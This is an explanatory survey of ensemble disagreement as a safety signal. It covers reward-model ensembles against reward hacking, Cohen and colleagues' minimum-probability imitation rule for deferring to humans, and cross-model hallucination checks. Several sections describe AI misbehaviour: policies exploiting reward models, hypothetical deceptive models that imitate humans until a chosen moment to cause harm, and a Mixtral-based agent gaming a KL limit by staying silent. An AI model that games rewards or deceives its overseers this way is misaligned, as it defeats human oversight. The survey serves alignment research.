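The researchers tested ensembles of five on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on two collections with unfamiliar categories. They measured the chance that a random unfamiliar image received a higher warning score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The diversity score roughly counts how many different answers the members give.

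| Warning score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | Wildlife (iNaturalist) | Everyday photographs (OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network's confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary ensemble's average confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary ensemble's diversity | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Agree to Disagree, diversity | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
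| Scalable diversification, diversity | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The ordinary ensemble's diversity was a poor warning sign, as in the experiment by Xia and Bouganis, but training its members to disagree made diversity much more useful. In the diversified ensemble that handled unfamiliar categories, the members averaged 1.36 different answers to a familiar photograph and 4.68 to a wildlife photograph. But the improvement over a single network's confidence was modest, because confidence already worked well on unfamiliar categories.

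The extra disagreement also reduced accuracy. An ordinary ensemble classified 85.5% of familiar images correctly, compared with 82.9% for the diversified ensemble used to detect unfamiliar categories. The researchers used a different diversified ensemble for corrupted images, and its accuracy was only 1.0%. Its five members gave five different answers to almost every image, familiar or not, and the diversity score was only slightly higher for the corrupted ones. Such an ensemble might serve as an alarm alongside a normal classifier but could not replace it.

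Rubinstein and colleagues also selected the ensembles that were best at detecting each type of unfamiliar image. An overseer who doesn't know in advance what will go wrong can't make that choice, so she should expect weaker results.

### How training exploits a reward model

A classifier usually receives unfamiliar photographs by chance. The test is harder for a reward model because training optimizes for answers it scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

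*Best-of-n selection* is the simplest example. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one answer in a thousand because it sounds confident. If n is four, this rarely matters. If n is 10,000, about ten answers are overrated, and the system will probably return one of them. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the language model to write more answers like the ones that scored well.

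Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that fits people's past choices can still be vulnerable because it must also be reliable on the answers that training leads to, which may be very different from those people have compared. The language model can learn to write repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. In a common pattern called *overoptimization*, the quality of the answers improves at first and then declines while the reward model's score keeps rising.

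An ensemble might help because an answer that one reward model overrates may get normal scores from the others. Developers can combine the scores in several ways:

- mean score = the average of the members' scores
- worst-case score = the lowest of the members' scores
- variance-penalized score = mean − λ × variance

The developer chooses the constant λ, which sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The following example uses five reward models and a λ of 0.5.

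| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A poor answer that one member overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 |
| A poor answer that all members overrate | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because of a single high score. The worst-case and variance-penalized scores correct this mistake. None of the three rules catches the last answer, because an error that all the members share produces no spread.

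Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are related. They derive all of them from one cautious score:

score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a member's score and β controls the caution. The result approaches the mean when β is very large and the worst case when β is close to zero. The first two terms of the formula's expansion give the variance-penalized score, which is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

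The variance-penalized approximation can differ greatly from the full formula. With β set to 1, the full formula gives the second answer in the table a score of 1.22, while the approximation gives −1.52, which is lower than any member's score. Under the approximation, a single unusually high score can therefore lower an answer's result more than slightly low scores from every member would.

### Early tests on reward models

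*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), an early test of reward-model ensembles, used the members' disagreement to choose which answers people should compare next, much as in query by committee. This worked no better than choosing at random.

Gleave and Irving then tested the ensemble on artificial data with a known amount of random noise. Disagreement between the members was only weakly related to their errors, even in the best case, though the relation grew stronger in larger ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving attributed this weakness partly to the members all coming from the same underlying language model.

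Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got better results when they penalized answers according to the ensemble's spread. Instead of paying people to judge every answer, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on its choices. In some tests they reversed 25% of the choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

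Each ensemble had five reward models built from the same pretrained language model. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. The researchers used the ensembles either to select from up to 12,500 answers per question or to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters through reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final quality of the answers by about 30% compared with single reward models, and by about 75% when some of the training choices had been reversed. Selecting by the worst-case or variance-penalized score showed no overoptimization, but selecting by the mean score did when the training choices contained errors, as expected, because a single high score can raise the mean.

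Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious scores alone only reduced it. They eliminated it when the researchers added a small *KL penalty*, which discourages the language model from moving far from its original behaviour. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimization, and a penalty that large made the answers noticeably worse.

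Coste and colleagues also recorded the variance between the reward models during reinforcement learning. It rose to about 2.5 to 3 times its initial level when they trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when they trained on the variance-penalized score with noisy data. A developer who trains on the mean could therefore treat a rapid rise in variance as a reason to stop and inspect the answers.

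*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses the same measurement, tracking the standard deviation of the members' scores while a model trains on their mean. In the paper, the model quickly finds answers that some members overrate and others don't. The paper also argues that cautious training on existing data, even where it helps at first, can make reward hacking worse if the developer later continues training on new answers.

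### Mistakes that every reward model makes

In their 2023 experiments, Coste and colleagues used another model's preferences and ensemble members that shared the same pretraining. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* is the shorter stage that turns the model into, for example, a reward model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences to study the effect of each training stage. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, so the models also saw different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversations, and writing factually accurate summaries.

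On ordinary test examples, the reward models performed almost equally well. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time on the Reddit and conversation tasks. Their disagreement increased further as reinforcement learning changed the answers.

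The researchers compared ensembles whose members were pretrained differently with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, a larger reward model judged whether the selected summaries were better than those from the original language model.

| Reward model used for selection | Summaries judged better |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
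| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

These figures are for the largest reward models and use the mean score. The rule for combining the members' scores generally made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Where the members came from therefore mattered more than how their scores were combined, which contrasts with the results of Coste and colleagues.

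The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so the two could share some mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a separate language model. Ensembles still performed better than single reward models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Developers may underestimate reward hacking if they check for it with a reward model similar to the one used in training.

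Some kinds of reward hacking remained even with different pretraining:

- In conversations, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and included fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong.

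The ensemble did not prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them. For example, people had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to summaries much longer than any in the data. Reinforcement learning had moved the language model toward outputs that all the reward models scored too highly.

A low spread is hard to interpret after training with a variance penalty. The penalty discourages answers that the reward models score differently, but not answers that they all overrate. If the reward models agree at the end of training, the answers may be good, or training may have removed only the mistakes that disagreement could reveal.

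An additional reward model that takes no part in training can provide a check. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model selected answers, reward models with different pretraining scored those answers much lower, while reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate them. Simple measurements, such as the length of answers or the share containing lists, can reveal changes that all the reward models miss, but a developer has to think of measuring these features.

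### Later approaches

The reward models in the two 2023 studies had no more than about 3 billion parameters, apart from the larger models used as judges. Running several large reward models throughout training takes a lot of computing power, so later researchers looked for designs that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarizes several. In one, the members share most of a network but have separate final layers. In another, each member has its own small set of additional weights (*LoRA*), which has proved better at preventing reward hacking than separate final layers alone. In a third, the weights of several reward models are averaged into a single model, which leaves no disagreement to measure.

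In these designs, members that share a network also share its pretraining, so they lose some of the diversity that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that even ensembles whose members were pretrained differently do not eliminate reward hacking, because their members share some failures.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty by combining the spread of an ensemble with disagreement among three simulated annotators. It reduces the reward by a proportion that grows with this combined uncertainty, rather than subtracting a fixed multiple of the spread. Because the annotators are simulated, the method still needs testing on the ways real people disagree.

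A developer can also measure how unusual an answer is without comparing reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty based on a reward model's *features*, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. The penalty grows as an answer's features move away from those of the examples used in the language model's initial fine-tuning. It could therefore flag an answer with unusual features even when every member of an ensemble overrates it. But a better answer may be unusual too, so a strong penalty could prevent the improvements that training is meant to produce.

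## Asking a human when plausible models disagree

A cautious reward score ranks an answer lower when models disagree about it, but a system can also leave the decision to a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed a rule for doing this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, first released in 2021, and proved how the rule behaves under certain assumptions.

Their system is an *imitation learner*, which watches a human *demonstrator* and tries to act as she would. Earlier proofs assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a learner that can't start again. Such a learner might not be able to recover from a mistake, so it asks the demonstrator when it is unsure what she would do.

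### The minimum-probability rule

Suppose the learner imitates a programmer who approves or rejects software changes. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts with a large collection of models of the programmer. Each model gives probabilities for her next decision, based on everything that has happened so far. Each also has a *prior weight*, which reflects how plausible it is before any evidence arrives.
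2. Whenever the programmer makes a decision, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that decision. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The results are the *posterior weights*. Decisions that the learner makes itself don't count as evidence.
3. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the most plausible ones, the *top set*. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
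4. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
5. It chooses an action with those probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the programmer to decide.

The developer sets α. If four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, an α of 0.1 keeps only the first two, because the third would need a weight of at least 9.9%. An α of 0.05 keeps the third as well, and an α of 0.01 keeps all four. A smaller α makes the learner more cautious, since more models can lower an action's probability.

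The table shows three cases with two models in the top set. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of approving and rejecting a change.

| First model | Second model | Lowest probabilities | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 30% | 10% |
| 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 80% |
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0% |

Averaging would give 50/50 in both the second and the third row, but the minimum rule distinguishes them. In the second row, the models' predictions contradict each other, so the learner usually asks. In the third, each model predicts that the programmer would choose at random, so the learner does too.

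If the first model is exactly right, the learner in the first row rejects 30% of changes without asking. It asks about another 10%, and the programmer rejects 30% of those, so 33% are rejected in total, compared with 30% if she made every decision. In general, if the true model is in the top set and the learner asks with probability q, no action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be if the human decided. These factors multiply over many decisions, so the learner stays close to the human's behaviour only if q becomes small.

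### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs assume that one model in the collection describes the demonstrator exactly and has a prior weight w above zero. Cohen and colleagues then show that:

- The chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance is at most one in a thousand.
- The learner asks less and less often. If it asks with probability q at each step, the expected sum of q³ over its whole lifetime is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions.
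- While the true model stays in the top set, the learner's own probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.
- While the true model stays in the top set, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely. This also requires that people and surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The limit on q³ does not limit the total number of questions. For example, the chance of asking at step t could fall as 1/√t, from 10% at step 100 to 1% at step 10,000. The cubes would then have a finite sum, but the learner would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in the first million.

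The guarantee about unlikely events is also weak unless the demonstrator would never cause them. If the demonstrator becomes a thousand times less likely to cause an event, the proven limit on the learner's probability of causing it falls by much less than a factor of a thousand. The learner's probability falls to zero only when the demonstrator's is exactly zero.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing four features each time, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop following the right pattern. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the learner queried the employee an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of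 20 runs. Clients requested recommendations in about three-eighths of the steps, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests.

If every model starts with the same weight, the proof limits the sum of q³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum in the simulation can't have averaged much more than 487. But the simulation suited the rule unusually well, because the true model was in the collection, a computer could calculate every weight, and the employee always answered.

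### Why one sound model can block a harmful action

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), posted on the research discussion site AI Alignment Forum, Michael Cohen presented the rule as a defence against deceptive models. A search for models that predict a human well could find one that pursues a goal of its own. It might predict accurately for years, then give a false prediction when doing so would most advance its goal. Researchers call a model with its own goal a *mesa-optimizer*, and ruling out harmful ones is part of *inner alignment*.

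Suppose the top set contains 100 equally weighted models of the programmer. 99 of them predict that she will certainly approve a change that exposes customer records, and one predicts that she will certainly reject it. A learner that sampled its action from the average prediction would approve the change 99% of the time. Under the minimum rule, approving and rejecting each have a lowest probability of zero, so the learner asks the programmer. If she rejects the change, the 99 models lose all their weight because they gave that decision a probability of zero.

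The remaining model only has to give the harmful action a low enough probability, because the learner never chooses an action with a higher probability than that model gives it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), which discusses a general version of the idea as the "consensus algorithm", points out that harmful models can then only agree with the sound model or block the output by disagreeing with it. Blocking is a problem because a single bad model in the top set can repeatedly send decisions to the human.

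### How many questions the learner needs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the problem of how many questions this can require in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He imagined N models, one of them right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single wrong model dissents while the rest agree with the right one. The learner can't tell a lone right model from a lone wrong one, so it has to ask every time. With a million equally plausible models, it would ask about a million times. A realistic model of a human could start with a prior weight far below one in a million.

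Cohen accepted that the number of questions could grow this fast in the worst case, and that the limit he proved grows even faster. But he thought the example was unrealistic, because most wrong models make obvious mistakes early. If each answer eliminates half of them, 20 answers reduce a million models to about one. The wrong models that survive longer are harder to eliminate, because they can predict the human accurately and deviate only once.

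Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a different rule that covers both stages. It assumes two possible actions and models that predict with certainty. The true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the harmful models together have a prior weight of at most ε. The sketch also assumes that the other models are safe to follow and that asking is always safe. The learner proceeds as follows:

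1. It discards every model with a prior weight below δ.
2. For each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving models on each side.
3. If one side leads by more than ε, or the other side has no models left, it takes the leading action.
4. Otherwise, it asks the human and eliminates the models that predicted the wrong answer.

Suppose ε is 5%. If 60% of the weight favours approval and 40% favours rejection, the learner approves. Even if every harmful model favoured approval, the others would still favour it by 55% to 40%. If the split were 51% to 49%, harmful models could have decided the result, so the learner would ask a human.

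While the surviving models' total weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only about nearly even splits, and each answer eliminates about half the weight. This takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model, and only about ε/δ models can remain, because each has a weight of at least δ. The total is therefore roughly:

questions ≈ log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the learner needs about 10 questions in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. Kosoy's rule needs fewer questions than Christiano's worst case because a few dissenting models can't override a large majority. But the developer has to know an upper limit on the total weight of the harmful models, which the minimum rule does not require.

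Christiano agreed that this settled the issue for humans who always make the same decision in the same situation. For unpredictable humans, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ, which would be a million in the example.

His larger concern was the size of ε/δ. Under a common way of setting prior weights, each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight. If an honest model of a human takes 100 bits more to describe than a harmful one, the ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, and no human could answer that many questions. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a harmful model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a long model of a human and then run it. Neither had a proof, and whether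 the approach is practical depends heavily on which of them is right.

### Models that behave well until one chosen moment

A model that imitates the human perfectly for years keeps its weight, so past evidence can't expose it. Cohen argued that although the learner asks fewer questions over time, it still asks when models disagree, however long ago it last asked. If the true model is still in the top set when a harmful model finally deviates, the two disagree and the learner asks the human.

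Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion, constructed a case that shows how much this depends on α. There are 10¹⁰ models with equal prior weights, and all but one are harmful. The harmful models copy the human until she is distracted, and then they all choose the same action, which kills her. Until then every model has the same weight, so the top set contains 1/α models, chosen arbitrarily. With α at 10⁻⁴, it contains 10,000 models and has a one-in-a-million chance of including the true one, so the learner would almost certainly act without asking. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains every model, so the true one blocks the action.

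The example is consistent with the proofs. With α at 10⁻⁴, the upper bound on the probability of losing the true model, α/w, is a million, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. A safe α must be well below the true model's prior weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating that weight. If a developer overestimates it and sets α too high, the top set may be unanimous only because the rule has excluded the model that would have disagreed.

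Participants also argued about whether harmful models would deviate together or separately. Separate deviations would take more of the human's time, since each one needs its own question. If the models deviated together, one answer would eliminate them all as long as the true model was in the top set, but the result would be catastrophic if it wasn't. Kosoy also noted that the rule controls only what the models output, so a harmful model might instead do damage through the physical side effects of its computation.

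### Whether any model is true, and what it costs to run them

The guarantees depend on the true model being in the collection. In theory, a developer can ensure this by including every possible program, provided that some program could reproduce the human's behaviour. In practice, Cohen and colleagues write, a computational model will never match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they do not prove it. An approximation might not be enough, because a nearly right model could still be badly wrong about a decision that all the other models also get wrong.

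Running the models is another obstacle. Christiano expected efficient AI systems to work with one hypothesis most of the time, so a rule that consults a great many could require far more computation. Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term inner alignment, noted that ordinary neural network training improves one model in small steps and does not keep a ranked list of all the models that would perform well. Kosoy suggested using a deep ensemble, or evolving a population of networks, to obtain several plausible models. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, especially if they are large.

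Cohen conceded that such networks could share errors. He claimed to have solved the problem only for an idealized learner that can calculate every model's weight.

A human also has to be available, with enough time to decide well. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking can't make a safe situation dangerous, though she acknowledged that this was open to question. A car travelling at speed can't wait for an answer, and Christiano worried that many AI systems might stop for help at the same time.

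### Why staying close to an average can fail

Adam Shimi, another participant in the 2021 discussion, objected that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates. Developers who want better performance often start with a model that predicts human behaviour and then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward. A penalty or fixed limit on the KL divergence between the resulting agent and the original predictor is meant to keep the agent close to the predictor.

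Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, argue that this protection can fail even when the humans are trustworthy and the predictor is excellent. The quantity in question is the *KL divergence*:

KL(agent, predictor) = sum over actions of agent's probability × ln(agent's probability / predictor's probability)

The KL divergence is zero if the agent and the predictor behave identically, and infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that the predictor gives zero probability. Suppose a human would never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a 1% probability. An agent that always takes this action has a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6, from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the human. A limit of 5 on the divergence from the predictor would therefore allow the agent to always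 take an action that the human would never take.

A careful predictor has to leave such possibilities open, especially in new situations. The paper's main proof is about an idealized predictor that averages over every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight. For each model of the human, these programs include another model that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts that the human will do whatever earns the agent a near-maximal reward.

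If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twin has about a millionth of the original model's weight. Past data can't reduce this share, because the two models have always made the same predictions. When the event occurs, the agent can start following the twin and continue indefinitely, which adds about 20 bits of KL divergence in total. More training data helps only by making first-time events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

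They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation, while Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. A second model rated how positive each reply was, and the agent received that rating as its reward. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 per conversation.

With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral rating of 0.5. The agent used most of its limit on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10, its shift towards silence was less complete.

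GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the agents' conversations with ones in which Mixtral played the teacher without further training. It chose the teacher without further training 84.7% of the time when the limit was 10 and 88.7% when it was 20. A limit of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep staying silent when a student spoke.

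The experiment supports the claim that a predictor gives simple, unhumanlike behaviour enough probability for an agent to exploit, but it doesn't test the whole proof. The proof concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximizes the reward, whereas silence is simple to describe regardless of the reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit average over models, and the paper describes both Mixtral and the training as too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

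As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the minimum-probability imitator. If the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. Divergence is calculated by dividing the agent's probabilities by the imitator's, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the human, and limiting the first also limits the second. In the earlier example, the two models give the forbidden action probabilities of 0% and 2%. The average is 1%, but the minimum is 0%, so any finite limit on divergence rules out the action.

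Sometimes no available action stays within the limit, and the agent has to stop or ask for help. The restriction could also prevent useful actions that no human would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept this loss and aim for an agent that is better than humans but less capable than it could be.

### Approximating the rule with neural networks

Before *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), researchers had already tried practical imitation learners that ask a human when their models disagree. Menda and colleagues (2019), for example, trained an ensemble of imitators that deferred to the demonstrator when its members disagreed enough, and found that this made the imitator more robust. The 2021 paper notes that this and similar experiments took place in settings that restart, where a mistake has limited consequences.

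An ensemble of neural networks is the obvious substitute for the top set. Using a few trained networks to represent all the plausible models is common practice in reinforcement learning, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). But if every network gives a harmful action a high probability, the minimum of those probabilities is also high, and the system doesn't ask the human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important alternative. They described finding a practical approximation of the rule in general as an open problem.

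This method is harder to use with language models because they write an answer in many small pieces, called tokens. If disagreement among the members created a 1% chance of asking the human at each token, the system would finish a 100-token answer without asking only 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement could be about wording. A developer might have to compare whole answers or proposed actions instead, and the proofs would not automatically apply to those comparisons.

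*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a method that partly resembles the minimum rule. It draws an ensemble of models of the environment and keeps those that predict the lowest future reward for an action, which makes an agent cautious about actions that might turn out badly. The method compares predicted rewards, whereas the imitation learner compares how likely a trusted human would be to take each action.

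Kosoy also suggested training a single network to decide when to ask, which would avoid the need to run an ensemble. The network would train on artificial problems, with a small reward for accurate predictions, no reward for asking, and a penalty for overstating the probability of an outcome. Hubinger objected that training might produce a network that had learned some other goal and only appeared to follow the reward. There would be no second model whose disagreement could stop it.

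## Comparing answers from separate instances

A system that runs a model several times on the same question needs a rule for when two answers count as different. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" differ as text but mean the same thing, so comparing the wording would raise false alarms. The methods in this section mostly compare meanings, final answers or probabilities. The information they provide depends on whether the instances differ only in random sampling, run on different models or receive different questions.

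### Repeated samples from one model

The simplest method, *self-consistency*, samples several answers and returns the most common one. The share of samples that agree with it serves as a confidence score. *Semantic entropy* uses the whole pattern of answers, including how the minority is divided. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works as follows:

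1. The system samples several answers to one question.
2. A smaller language model compares the answers in pairs. If each answer implies the other, the two go into the same group.
3. The system calculates p, the share of the answers in each group.
4. It calculates the entropy of the shares, which is −Σ p ln p.

Suppose ten answers, grouped by meaning, fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 *nats*, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with all different meanings give 2.30.

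Semantic entropy can distinguish cases that have the same self-consistency score. Suppose seven of ten answers agree. The entropy is 0.61 if the other three agree on a rival answer, and 0.94 if they all differ. The majority has 70% of the answers in both cases, but the model's answers vary more in the second.

Researchers usually judge such scores by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure that Rubinstein and colleagues used for unfamiliar photographs. Here it is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would again give 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.80 and 0, and two right answers score 0.33 and 0. This gives four pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The first wrong answer scores higher in both of its pairs, while the second, which never varied,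 ties in one and scores lower in the other, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Resampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such mistakes become more common when developers turn a language model into a chat assistant. They tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after that training and counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token.

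The original models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the chat versions made 560 to 2,061. When the researchers sampled ten new answers for each of the chat versions' confident errors, 68.4% of the errors persisted, meaning the model named the same wrong person, place or thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the original models and 0.51, barely better than guessing, on the chat versions.

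They traced the increase through the published stages of Tülu 3, a chat model built on Meta's Llama. The original model made 63 confident errors. Training on example answers raised the number to 258, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to 852.

Part of their explanation is that preference training rewards a model for widening the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. The standard method never stops rewarding a wider gap, even when the model hasn't learned the facts. In the confident answers they examined, the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates for the next token grew to more than 4 points. A gap of 4 makes the first candidate e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the ratio to about 300, so ten samples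 would rarely include the second candidate.

Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of each chat model's wrong answers. The AUROC of 0.51 doesn't apply to chat models in general, since Gorbett and Jana measured an average of 0.80 for semantic entropy with small chat models on trivia questions. Many of Huang and colleagues' questions were about obscure subjects, which may explain some of the difference.

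Semantic entropy also performs poorly on popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common false beliefs. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on the same four.

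Resampling therefore did not reveal all the information the models carried about which answers were true. But the probes needed labelled examples, and the models read answers supplied by the researchers instead of writing their own. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other collections.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem in one chat model by withholding answers that varied between samples. This removed only 6.8% of the model's confident errors and kept 97.4% of its confident right answers. Changing the training worked better. When they capped the gap that preference training could reward, a model made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than under the standard method after eight passes through the training data, but only 2.4% fewer after one pass.

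### A second model reads the answer

A model from another developer may not share the mistake, and it can reveal this without writing an answer of its own. In the earlier example, a Qwen model gave a low probability to a Llama model's answer of "1942". Gorbett and Jana turn such probabilities into a score called *cross-model perplexity*:

cross-model perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the second model gives to each token of the first model's answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, to which the second model gives probabilities of 50% and 2%. The average logarithm is −2.30, so the perplexity is 10, the same as if the second model had given equal probability to ten options at each step. If it gave both tokens 90%, the perplexity would be 1.11.

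The same pass through the second model also gives *cross-model entropy*, which measures that model's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote. Either score needs only this one pass, whereas semantic entropy needs several new answers and another model to group them.

Gorbett and Jana compared these scores on four sets of questions. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the first's.

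| Warning score | General-knowledge exam | Trivia with a text to consult | Trivia from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

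Comparing the second model's own answer with the first model's worked better than cross-model perplexity on all four sets. The difference was largest in mathematics, where two correct solutions can reach the same number with different words and steps. This check takes more compute because the second model has to write a full solution.

Some of its success comes from pairing weak models with much stronger ones. Gemma-270M solved 5% of the mathematics problems and Qwen-7B solved 90%, so when their answers differed, Gemma was almost always wrong. The AUROC for this pair was 0.96, but a developer who had both models would use Qwen's answer.

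Pairs of models with similar ability are a fairer test of what disagreement adds. Mistral-7B solved 54% of the problems and Llama-3-8B solved 61%. Comparing their answers identified Mistral's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.82, about the same as the 0.83 from resampling Mistral alone.

How well cross-model perplexity identified wrong answers varied widely between pairs of models. It worked well when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers on the general-knowledge exam, with an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing. But when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a text to consult, the AUROC was 0.42, which means that Qwen tended to assign higher perplexity to right answers than to wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85 on the same questions.

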